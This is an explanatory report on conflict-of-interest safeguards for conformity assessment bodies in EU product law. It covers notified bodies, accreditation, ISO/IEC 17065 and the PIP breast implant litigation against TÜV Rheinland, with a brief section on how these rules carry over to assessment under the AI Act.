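# Conflict of interest rules for conformity assessment bodies and their application to AI

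## Who checks products, who pays the checkers, and where conflicts arise

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements, usually set by a law or technical standard. In the European Union, a manufacturer puts the CE marking on a toy or a boiler to show that the product has been through this assessment. The manufacturer may do the whole assessment itself for many products, but for riskier ones the law often requires an outside organisation to take part. The manufacturer chooses and pays this organisation, which in many cases is a private company.

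The weakness of that arrangement is that the outside assessor earns its income from companies whose products it may have to reject. Legislators, standards organisations and public supervisors have developed safeguards against this conflict of interest over several decades, with mixed results. The EU has based its AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, on the same approach, so how well those safeguards have worked matters for AI systems too.

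### Kinds of assessment

The field takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. It defines inspection as examining an object and deciding whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

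A steel tank for compressed gas might go through testing, inspection and certification. A laboratory tests the tank by pumping water into it and recording the pressure at which it deforms. An engineer inspects it by looking over the welds. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate. An assessor's interests can influence some of these activities more than others. A pressure reading is hard to distort, although the choice of which tank to test can still be biased. An opinion on whether a weld is good enough is much easier to sway, often without the inspector noticing.

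ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object checks it. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the object, as when a buyer audits a supplier. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

An assessment can be first-party even when outsiders carry it out. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audits but keeps control of the work, ISO/IEC still class the audits as first-party. An assessor can also have a contract with the manufacturer and remain third-party, since ISO/IEC warn against confusing these labels with the legal parties to a contract. A buyer can therefore infer something about who controls an assessor from the label "third-party", but not who pays it.

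### One product's path through the system

Suppose an Austrian company makes such tanks and wants to sell them across the EU. According to the European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the manufacturer is always responsible for the tank's conformity, whoever else takes part. The company designs the tank, tests it and writes the technical documentation. Who then assesses its conformity depends on the law for that type of product. Some laws let the manufacturer carry out all the checks and declare that the product conforms. A few allow an accredited in-house body, a separate part of the manufacturer's organisation that does only conformity assessment. Others require a notified body, an external body that an EU member state has designated for the task.

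Assume that this tank needs a notified body. The company may choose any body in the EU with the right designation, and it picks one in Italy. The European Commission's *Notified bodies* page describes conformity assessment as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest". The manufacturer is the client and pays for the assessment, which is supposed to benefit the public. In the medical device sector, notified bodies must publish their standard fees, and Casus Consulting (2024) reported that the Commission had listed where to find the price schedules of all 49 bodies working under the main device regulation.

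The Italian body examines a specimen of the tank against the legal requirements and, if the specimen passes, issues a certificate for that type. Tanks from the production line are then checked against the approved specimen. The body may take the manufacturer's own test results into account if it justifies doing so and accepts full responsibility for them, so even a third-party assessment can rest partly on first-party evidence. The body must also run additional tests of its own. Once the manufacturer has the certificates, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

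The Italian body's own supervisors include Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body. Accreditation is a formal finding that a conformity assessment body is competent and impartial for a stated activity, such as inspecting certain categories of pressure equipment. Accreditation bodies may charge for this, so the Italian body pays Accredia much as the manufacturer paid the Italian body. But it cannot choose its accreditation body, because each member state may have at most one and applicants must use the one in their own country, with narrow exceptions.

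European cooperation for Accreditation, the association of these national bodies, explains that conformity assessment bodies could otherwise shop around for accreditation certificates. In the 1990s accreditation was becoming a competitive business, which in the European Commission's view damaged its credibility as the last level of control. EU law now requires accreditation bodies to operate on a not-for-profit basis and bars them from competing with, advising or owning shares in the bodies they assess. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate them at least every four years. At world level, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has combined the work of two older organisations, ILAC and IAF, since 1 January 2026, though the older names still appear in many documents.

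An accredited organisation becomes a notified body only when the Italian notifying authority designates it and informs the Commission and the other member states. The notifying authority is a public body, most often the part of the national administration responsible for the law in question. It usually relies on accreditation as evidence of competence, though a state may carry out the evaluation itself if it documents how. The authority must keep monitoring the body and can suspend or withdraw the designation.

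The Commission can ask questions about a notified body and take the member state to court, but it can remove the body from the EU list only after the Court of Justice has ruled against that state. A certificate from any one notified body gives a product access to the whole EU market, so buyers in every member state depend on how strictly one national authority oversees that body.

Market surveillance authorities are public authorities that check products, such as the tanks, once they are on sale. They can order a withdrawal or a recall. The European Commission considers it inappropriate for them to serve as notified bodies as well, because the same organisation would then be checking products it had approved. The separation is not complete in practice, since surveillance authorities for explosives and fireworks commonly rely on notified bodies' tests, provided there is no conflict of interest.

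Manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess their products, and notified bodies pay the accreditation bodies that assess them. Only manufacturers can switch to a competing assessor. EU lawmakers saw competition among accreditation bodies as a danger and abolished it, but they kept it among notified bodies. The practical arguments for keeping it are that manufacturers need assessors with specialist knowledge and free capacity, and that the European Commission expects notified bodies to avoid burdening manufacturers unnecessarily. However, the same concern about shopping around applies to both markets.

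### Independence and impartiality

In conformity assessment, independence and impartiality mean different things. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment. EU product law extends independence beyond freedom from control. For instance, a notified body must not have advised the manufacturer on the design of the product it assesses, even if the manufacturer never controlled the body. In this broader sense, independence means that the assessor has no ties to the assessed party through ownership, employment, money or shared work.

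An outsider can look for such ties in share registers, contracts and employment records. Impartiality is much harder to observe because it is a quality of someone's judgement. Regulators who want unbiased judgement therefore often write rules about ties instead.

Independence and impartiality do not always go together. An accredited in-house body belongs to the manufacturer, yet EU law holds it to the same standard of impartiality as an external body. A separate firm may be lenient with a client that supplies a third of its income, even if the two have no shareholders in common. The definition of objectivity in ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, allows for such cases. It requires that conflicts of interest either do not exist or "are resolved so as not to adversely influence" the body's work, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Impartiality*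 entry. A certifier that depends on client fees could hardly meet the first condition, so it has to rely on the second, and outsiders then have to judge whether it has resolved the conflict.

### Five threats to impartiality

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the standard for bodies that certify management systems (a company's procedures for controlling quality, for example), acknowledges that the certifier's revenue comes from its client and that this is "a potential threat to impartiality". It then lists self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation as threats. Ownership should be treated as a separate threat because it can permanently align the assessor's interests with those of one company.

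- Self-interest: the assessor stands to gain or lose from the result. A certifier passes a doubtful product because the client's yearly fees cover two salaries.
- Self-review: the assessor judges its own work. A consultant who helped a factory write its quality manual comes back a year later to audit the manual.
- Familiarity: the assessor trusts people it should be checking. An auditor on a tenth annual visit accepts the plant manager's word in place of test records.
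- Intimidation: the assessor feels coerced. A client hints that it will ask for a different auditor if the report contains a serious finding.
- Ownership: the assessor belongs to the maker or to one of the maker's rivals. A laboratory owned by a tank manufacturer has a reason to pass its parent's tanks and a reason to find fault with a competitor's.

A single arrangement can raise several of these threats. Accredia's (2019) guidance for auditing certifiers lists both own interest and self-assessment as risks when a body provides consultancy and also issues certificates. The body would have a second source of income to protect, and an honest audit might require it to criticise its own advice. ISO/IEC allow a certifier to explain what a requirement means, but not to provide solutions tailored to the client, such as writing its procedures. The problem can also arise within a corporate group.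 The European Commission holds that a notified body cannot assess a product on which its subsidiary has advised the manufacturer.

Intimidation and self-interest are hard to separate where clients can choose their assessor. A manufacturer that can choose among dozens of notified bodies does not need to threaten one, because both sides know it can take its next contract elsewhere. As a partial check, notified bodies must report negative results to other bodies that assess the same kind of product, so a manufacturer that one body has rejected cannot count on the next being unaware of it. But this requirement does not stop a manufacturer from asking around beforehand and avoiding the strict body.

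ISO/IEC forbid a certifier from certifying its own wholly owned subsidiary. For lesser threats to impartiality, they ask the certifier to document the risk, reduce it, and have its top management decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Client fees are handled this way because banning them would end the business model. The managers of the company that receives the money therefore decide how much financial pressure is acceptable, which is one reason outside supervision is so important in this system.

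### The same structure in AI

Client-paid assessment and self-assessment by manufacturers both occur in AI too. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the German accreditation body, notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own names. For many sensitive uses, however, including education, employment and law enforcement, providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems without such a body, under a procedure called internal control. Much of the safety testing of the most capable AI models is also first-party, meaning that the developers run it themselves.

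The European Commission defends accredited in-house bodies on the ground that, for new and complex products, the know-how for testing may remain inside the manufacturer. The same is true of advanced AI, so there is a serious case for letting developers test their own systems. But EU law requires that an in-house body be separate from the design, production and commercial departments, and that a national accreditation body has examined it. Internal control under the AI Act carries no such conditions, and a developer that tests its own models voluntarily can organise the work as it likes. The question for AI is which safeguards designed for products like the steel tank would still work when the developer pays for the assessment, carries out much of it, and may know more about the system than anyone who could check the result.

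## EU rules for notified bodies before and after the PIP breast implant scandal

EU laws on lifts, toys, machines and many other products contain similar rules on notified bodies, because lawmakers take them from a common template. That template, *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), lists in Article R17 the conditions that a conformity assessment body must meet before a member state can notify it. The template binds notified bodies only once a law on a particular type of product adopts it. The EU's railway interoperability directive, for example, adopts it almost word for word in its chapter on *Conformity assessment bodies*. Lawmakers can depart from the template if they give reasons, and the European Parliament and Council named medical devices as a sector that might need its own version.

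The system's best-known failure came later, in medical devices. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland kept certifying PIP's quality system. The EU responded with much more detailed rules for notified bodies in the medical device sector but left the general template unchanged.

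### The general template

Article R17 requires a notified body to be a third party. It must also be a legal person under national law, so authorities and claimants know whom to hold responsible.

The template makes one exception on ownership. A body that belongs to a trade association can qualify even if the association's members design, make or use the products it assesses, provided that the body demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. Article R17 does not specify what counts as proof. An association of fifty manufacturers has less reason than a single owner to favour any one product, but its members may all benefit from lenient assessments and may all dislike a new competitor.

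Article R17 also bars the body, its top managers and its assessment staff from designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the products they assess, and from representing anyone who does. A second rule bars them from taking a direct part in such work or in marketing the products, so it covers an engineer who helps with a design without being its official designer. A body may still use assessed products that it needs for its own operations, such as a lift it has certified.

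Article R17 prohibits notified bodies from any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement or integrity, and specifically from consultancy. It does not define consultancy or set a cooling-off period, a minimum time between working for a company and assessing it. Read literally, these rules would allow an engineer to leave a manufacturer in March and inspect its products in April, as long as she had no direct part in making them.

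EU rules forbid notified bodies from tying the pay of top managers and assessment staff to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. Such pay would reward staff for rushing assessments or being lenient. However, the rule covers only pay. The body's own income still grows with the number of clients it keeps, and a manager's career may depend on that income even if her salary does not.

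Article R17 also requires bodies and their staff to be free from "all pressures and inducements, particularly financial", that might influence their judgement. EU law allows manufacturers to pay these bodies fees, so the clause can only sensibly apply to additional inducements, such as gifts or the promise of other business, although read literally it would rule out the fees too.

Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability or carries out the assessment itself. Their staff must also keep what they learn secret, except from the authorities of the member state where they work. Without that protection, manufacturers would be unlikely to hand over their designs. But secrecy also prevents patients and buyers from checking how thorough an assessment was. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reported in 2023 that patients, victims and court experts wanted judges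 to order the disclosure of clinical data held by manufacturers and notified bodies.

Notified bodies often subcontract part of their work or give it to subsidiaries, so Article R20 extends the conditions of Article R17 to both. The notified body must inform its notifying authority, keep records of the subcontractor's qualifications and work, and take full responsibility for that work wherever it takes place. It also needs the manufacturer's consent to delegate the work. This protects the manufacturer's trade secrets, but it also lets the manufacturer veto outside inspectors who would visit its factory.

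The template also sets conditions for notifying authorities, which may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies they oversee. The people who assess a body may not decide whether to notify it. After a notification, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, and two months if it is not. If a notified body later fails to meet the conditions or neglects its duties, Article R25 requires the authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification, depending on how serious the failure is. Article R26 requires the Commission to investigate any doubts about a body's competence. If the doubts prove justified, the Commission must ask the member state to take corrective measures.

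### What TÜV Rheinland certified and inspected

PIP's implants came under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which had its own criteria for the independence and expertise of notified bodies. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for a procedure called full quality assurance. Under this procedure, the notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system, examined the product's design dossier and then carried out periodic surveillance. It could ask for tests of finished devices, but the directive did not require any.

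The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The EU had meanwhile moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP also needed a certificate for the design. According to the ruling, PIP submitted the design dossier on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate 19 days later. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company, carried out the audits or took part in them.

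The dossier specified a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. French criminal investigators established that, from October 2002, PIP had used a different gel. Academic lawyers Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, write that PIP decided to switch earlier, around 2000, because of cost. PIP used the two gels at random, so some implants contained the approved gel and others industrial silicone.

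TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt* after the claimant. According to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants during that time. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports thirteen checks from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

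PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before each visit and deleted purchases of it from the company's purchasing database. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP also falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. But the Cour de cassation, relying on the criminal investigation, reports that PIP did not falsify its records of purchases from NuSil. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. If the court is right, an auditor could have found the fraud by comparing PIP's purchases from NuSil with the number of implants it made.

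The French medicines and devices agency inspected PIP's factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, after receiving information about possible problems, and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that nearly one million implants were sold worldwide between 2001 and 2010 and that there were about 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed. By 2015, French health authorities had counted 7,500 women with adverse events such as leaks or inflammation. Because PIP mixed its gels at random, a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed.

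PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for aggravated fraud and for swindling TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, which was therefore a victim in the criminal case. PIP was bankrupt and could no longer pay compensation, so the civil courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was also at fault.

### The EU Court's ruling in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification exists to let manufacturers sell their products, so TÜV Rheinland had not been acting to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required.

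The Court of Justice, unlike the German appeal court, held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect the end users of medical devices. But it found that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, although the directive allowed them to.

Despite that discretion, a notified body that has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court reasoned that otherwise the body's duty to suspend or withdraw certificates would be "a dead letter". The Court left national law to determine when a notified body that breaches this duty must compensate patients. It also held that compulsory insurance does not by itself give patients a right to claim against the notified body.

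Under the ruling, a notified body has to make a surprise visit only if it has evidence of a problem, but it may need a surprise visit to find that evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen consider it very unlikely that announced inspections alone would uncover a fraud like PIP's. They add that certification was never designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

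The German court applied the ruling in June 2017 and rejected Schmitt's claim for good. It could not conclude from the facts she had put forward that TÜV Rheinland knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

### The French liability rulings

French courts heard much larger claims and changed their position more than once. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen cover the litigation up to 2017. The later stages are covered in the appeal court's press release (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021), press reports, and a legal survey by Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

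| Date | French court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to 1,599 women and six distributors |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable; reverses the 2013 judgment |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in a second action by over 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Sets aside the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
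| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable; admits 13,456 claims and rejects 6,205 |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms fault; sends questions about damages to Lyon |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | Accepts again that the certifier can be liable |

In 2015 the Aix court largely agreed with the German judges that the fraud was too cunning for TÜV Rheinland to have discovered. It reached the opposite conclusion when it heard the second action in 2021. It held that the notified body had to check where raw materials came from, especially for a product already suspected of harming patients, and that the quantities of gel in PIP's accounts would then have justified further investigation, including surprise visits.

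The Cour de cassation upheld that finding of fault in May 2023 on somewhat narrower grounds. Following *Schmitt*, it accepted that a notified body has no standing duty to audit a client's purchases. But it noted that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009, and had told criminal investigators that this was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. The NuSil orders were therefore missing from records that the auditors acknowledged reviewing, which gave them the evidence that triggers the duty to act. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Simply asking NuSil about its deliveries would also have helped.

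The German and French results differed largely because the courts worked from different facts. The German case was referred to the Court of Justice of the EU on the basis that TÜV Rheinland had never looked at business records, and the law did not generally require it to. The French courts had the criminal file, which showed that auditors had looked at purchasing records and missed an obvious anomaly. An assessor that had never looked at those records might have been in a stronger legal position, which gives notified bodies a reason to inspect as little as possible.

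The rulings of May 2023 left open how much TÜV Rheinland owes and to whom. The Cour de cassation set aside part of the Aix judgment because the Aix court had counted the consequences of TÜV Rheinland's fault from April 2001, although it had itself found that the fraud began later. The Cour de cassation also rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006, since the purchasing records gave reason for doubt earlier. Women outside the EU can also claim, on the ground that the CE marking inspires confidence beyond the EU's borders.

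Courts have awarded individual women modest sums so far. In 2021, the Aix court confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 per woman for anxiety. Reuters reported a later order to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

### Failures of independence and failures of vigilance

Most of what went wrong at PIP involved the scope of the assessment and the vigilance of the auditors. The directive let TÜV Rheinland certify a quality system and a design without testing any implants, and it let auditors announce every visit. The auditors also overlooked the missing gel purchases, a mistake that an assessor with no financial interest in PIP could have made.

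Article R17 would not have helped much either. It deals mainly with ties between the assessor and the manufacturer and contains nothing on surprise visits or raw materials. The French court did not base TÜV Rheinland's liability on shares in PIP, on advice about implant design or on pay linked to certificates.

The auditors from the French sister company also lost their impartiality. A second ruling of the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes how they found significant and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. They then played down these findings and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The court also faulted the French company for its growing closeness to PIP. This closeness is an example of the familiarity threat, and it developed without any of the formal ties that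 Article R17 prohibits.

Claimants also argued that the French subsidiary was not technically qualified for the audits its parent delegated to it. The Toulon court found the subsidiary's involvement improper, but the appeal court reversed that finding, and the Cour de cassation agreed that the subcontracting was lawful. The subsidiary was still liable for its own carelessness.

The auditors' familiarity with PIP and their poor vigilance probably made each other worse. Under *Schmitt*, a notified body must investigate when it has evidence of a problem, and its auditors record that evidence. When they understated PIP's shortcomings, they also weakened the case for a surprise visit. Fees may have played a part, since PIP was a paying client for more than twelve years, but it is hard to tell how much they mattered because the courts could establish what the auditors had missed without establishing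 why.

### The rules that followed

The Commission began with supervision. A single national authority had supervised each notified body. In September 2013, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 920/2013, which required officials from two other member states and the Commission to take part in assessing medical device bodies. This made it harder for a lenient or poorly staffed authority to approve a weak body unnoticed.

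A non-binding Commission recommendation from the same month asked notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. Four years later, the EU court added to the confusion by finding in *Schmitt* that notified bodies had no general duty to make such visits. The trade publication Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* described uncertainty about whether they still needed to do so.

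The Medical Device Regulation was adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Annex VII sets the conditions for notified bodies, and Annex IX describes how they must audit quality systems. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or of material from the production line. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one such visit would have taken place during it.

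For class III devices, surveillance must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities of material bought or produced match the number of finished devices. Nobody made this comparison at PIP. The requirement also removes the perverse advantage of never examining a manufacturer's records, at least for the riskiest products.

Several rules address familiarity and personal ties. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Staff who used to work for a client, or who advised it on medical devices, may not assess that client or its corporate group for three years. Article R17 has no such cooling-off period. Notified bodies must document new hires' earlier consultancy work and publish their top managers' declarations of interest. Auditor rotation would have been the most relevant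 of these rules at PIP, but it applies to individuals, so the same notified body can still audit a client for decades.

Annex VII is more specific about consultancy than the general template. It bars notified bodies from advising the manufacturer, its suppliers or its commercial competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices or processes under assessment. A notified body also may not have links to an organisation that provides such advice, so it cannot offer the advice through a sister company. It may still provide general training that is not tailored to a client.

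The Regulation also bars a notified body from subcontracting the auditing of quality systems as a whole, though it can use outside auditors for parts of the work. If this rule had applied in PIP's time, TÜV Rheinland would have had to keep a larger role in any audit that its French sister company carried out alone.

Joint assessment is now a permanent part of designation. The assessment team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. National authorities must also monitor their notified bodies every year. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

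### Objections from notified bodies and manufacturers

In its appeal to the Cour de cassation, TÜV Rheinland argued against wider duties on practical grounds. It said that to compare gel purchases with production, auditors would have to pick out one product among the many raw materials PIP bought, identify the right implants, work out how much gel they needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It considered this reasonable only where there was already some sign of trouble.

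This objection is weak for PIP, which bought no approved gel in 2004. It would be stronger for a manufacturer that replaced a tenth of its material, because a stock check could easily miss that. Auditors who spend days on accounts also have less time for the rest of the factory. Testing samples is a useful second safeguard, though a manufacturer that mixes materials at random can still pass if the sample happens to contain only approved material.

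TÜV Rheinland also argued that complaint data had shown no sign of a problem. The rupture rate for PIP's gel implants was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, which it described as average for the industry, and rose only at the end of 2009. The court did not need to decide this point because the purchasing records were enough. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, told the news agency AFP that she regretted that claimants were pursuing the company that validated PIP's processes when PIP had committed the deception, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Her point about moral blame is fair, but a notified body is still bound by a duty that exists to protect patients.

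Manufacturers complain mainly about cost and delay. The stricter conditions slowed designation while notified bodies also had to reassess thousands of existing devices. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. That year, Prescrire expected the stronger powers of notified bodies to take several years to have an effect.

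Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, has raised a similar concern about the AI Act. Medical device bodies may need a new designation to assess AI, and the association expects there to be less than two years for both the designations and the product assessments. It cites earlier experience with product regulations and warns of bottlenecks.

A shortage of notified bodies may make them more independent, because a manufacturer that has waited a year for an appointment can hardly threaten to go elsewhere if the assessor is strict. But an overloaded assessor has less time to look for anomalies, and the auditors at PIP missed a large one even though they were not overloaded.

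### Planned reforms

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation to reduce costs and delays. The proposal would mainly lighten procedures, for example by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, and would keep the basic requirement that notified bodies be independent. But the PIP scandal suggests that procedures deserve as much attention as independence rules, because a body that meets every condition on ownership and pay can still miss a fraud if it checks too little.

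One part of the proposal would provide for structured dialogue between manufacturers and notified bodies before and during an assessment, which comes close to the consultancy that notified bodies are banned from offering. Manufacturers want to know early what evidence they will need, and notified bodies can legitimately tell them. But an assessor that explains a requirement in enough detail may end up designing the solution it later has to judge.

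The Commission also plans to revise the New Legislative Framework, the set of general product rules that includes Decision 768/2008/EC. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote about the plan in 2026, a public consultation was still under way and the Commission had not published a specific proposal, so it was too early to tell whether the revised framework would adopt anything from the medical device rules, such as auditor rotation or a cooling-off period.

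Even a much stricter Article R17 would take time to apply to notified bodies. Jacobs and colleagues point out that lawmakers would have to write changes to the Decision's assessment procedures into each product law, and could alter them again as they did so. The same is true of the conditions for notified bodies. Changes to the accompanying regulation on accreditation and market surveillance would take effect immediately, but it does not contain the independence rules for notified bodies. The AI Act has its own version of those rules in Article 31, which would stay the same until lawmakers amended the Act as well.

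## ISO/IEC 17065 and the accreditation bodies that enforce it

EU product law lists the ties that a notified body must avoid, but gives little detail on how the body should organise itself to avoid them. Much of that detail comes from ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO published it to replace a 1996 guide and listed better impartiality requirements among the main changes (ISO, 2012). Private certification schemes also use the standard, so it applies to many certifiers that are not notified bodies. ISO sells the full text, but USDA (2019), a checklist for certifiers seeking US Department of Agriculture approval, reproduces the main clauses with their notes.

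Accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier meets ISO/IEC 17065, and the certifier pays them to do so. How well the standard is enforced therefore depends on how strict accreditation bodies are willing to be with organisations that fund them.

### The search for risks to impartiality

Clause 4.2.3 requires a certifier to identify risks to its impartiality "on an ongoing basis". ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, guidance from an American accreditation body, distinguishes identifying a risk from responding to one. The certifier must look for risks continuously and may not wait for a complaint. The standard suggests looking at ownership, governance, management, staff, shared resources, finances, contracts, marketing, and commissions for bringing in new clients.

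Certifiers get part of this information from their own people. Everyone involved in certification must sign a commitment to declare their own and their employer's past and present links with the suppliers or designers of the products they will work on. They must also reveal any other conflict of interest they know of.

A certifier that has found a risk must be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises that risk. The word "minimises" leaves certifiers a lot of discretion, especially over financial risks. In its guidance on the similar standard for management system certifiers, Accredia accepts even a certifier with a single client, as long as the certifier manages the threat in its risk analysis. Accredia responds to such cases with closer surveillance and examines the balance sheet, but it does not limit the share of income that may come from one client.

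### What the certifier may not do

Clause 4.2.6 flatly prohibits the certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any other entity under its "organisational control" from designing, manufacturing, installing, distributing or maintaining a product that the certifier certifies. They may not offer consultancy to the certifier's clients. If certification includes an evaluation of the client's management system, they also may not advise the client on that system or carry out its internal audits.

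The standard defines consultancy as participation in designing, manufacturing, installing, maintaining or distributing a product that the body certifies or will certify. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, so a lift certifier that helps a lift maker choose a payroll system is not providing consultancy under the standard.

European cooperation for Accreditation (European Accreditation) answered in *Question 48.14* (2024) that the standard does not strictly prohibit a certifier from advising a client in a field unrelated to the certified product. The certifier must, however, evaluate the risks to its impartiality and the possible conflicts of interest. European Accreditation publishes these answers as the consensus of its certification committee. They are for information only, but are meant to harmonise how accreditation bodies in different countries apply the standard.

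The ban therefore targets self-review and does much less about self-interest. A certifier might earn ten times as much from a payroll project for a client as from the client's certificate, and the only safeguard would be the certifier's own risk analysis.

European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) gives more detailed guidance, sorting sixteen activities into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It covers product certifiers and bodies seeking accreditation to become notified bodies. Some of its classifications are listed below.

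| Activity | Acceptable? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a product for a manufacturer | No | None; the ban includes manufacturers that are not clients |
| Helping to choose materials for a design | No | None; the ban includes manufacturers that are not clients |
| Testing a product during its design phase | Yes | Staff recommend no solutions and do not later assess the product |
| Finding out why a product failed | Yes | The report stops at the diagnosis |
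| Training on certification requirements | Yes | Courses are generic and contain no case studies from the client |
| Supplying templates for the technical file | Yes | Templates are blank, generic and public |
| Internal audits of products or processes | Only for non-clients | At least two years pass before any certification |

For activities that are acceptable with conditions, the certifier must give its accreditation body detailed proof that it meets those conditions. In some cases the proof includes a recorded commitment by the certifier's technicians not to recommend solutions.

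In practice, it can be difficult to separate a diagnosis from a solution. If a laboratory reports that a hinge broke because the pin was two millimetres too thin, the manufacturer can easily infer the fix, and the same laboratory may later have to assess the thicker pin. But testing would be much less useful if laboratories were not allowed to explain failures. European Accreditation's compromise seems reasonable, although it relies on technicians withholding some of what they know.

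The guidance is also stricter than the standard on consultancy. Clause 4.2.6 forbids consultancy to the certifier's clients, while European Accreditation rejects design advice even to manufacturers that are not clients. It is concerned that a certifier that helps one manufacturer would gain an interest in how that manufacturer's competitors fare, and some of those competitors may be the certifier's clients.

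### Related companies and people who used to advise

The prohibitions in clause 4.2.6 apply both to a certifier and to any entity under its organisational control, which matters because many certifiers belong to corporate groups that also sell advice. A certifier controls another entity if it owns most or all of it, has a majority on its board, or holds documented authority over it within a network of companies linked by ownership or board control.

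Clauses 4.2.7 and 4.2.8 cover looser relationships. If a related company makes the certified product or offers consultancy, the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers may not be involved in that company's activities. The related company's staff may not help manage the certifier, review evaluations or decide on certificates. These rules do not mention the people who test or inspect the product. Their impartiality falls under other standards, mainly ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection and ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories.

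Clause 4.2.9 prohibits a certifier from marketing its services as linked with those of a consultancy, or suggesting that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy. ANAB considers even a hyperlink from a certifier's website to a consultant's website a violation.

European accreditation bodies have applied a similar rule for management system certifiers less strictly. UKAS's *Relationship between CBs and Consultants* describes a 2013 case in which a certifier let "recognised consultants" use a logo with its name. The European committee objected to the logo and the word "recognised" because clients could take them as an endorsement. But it accepted that a certifier could give clients a neutral list of consultants if it told them that the choice was theirs and would bring no advantage. ANAB's reading is easier to enforce because an assessor can spot a link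 more readily than an implied endorsement.

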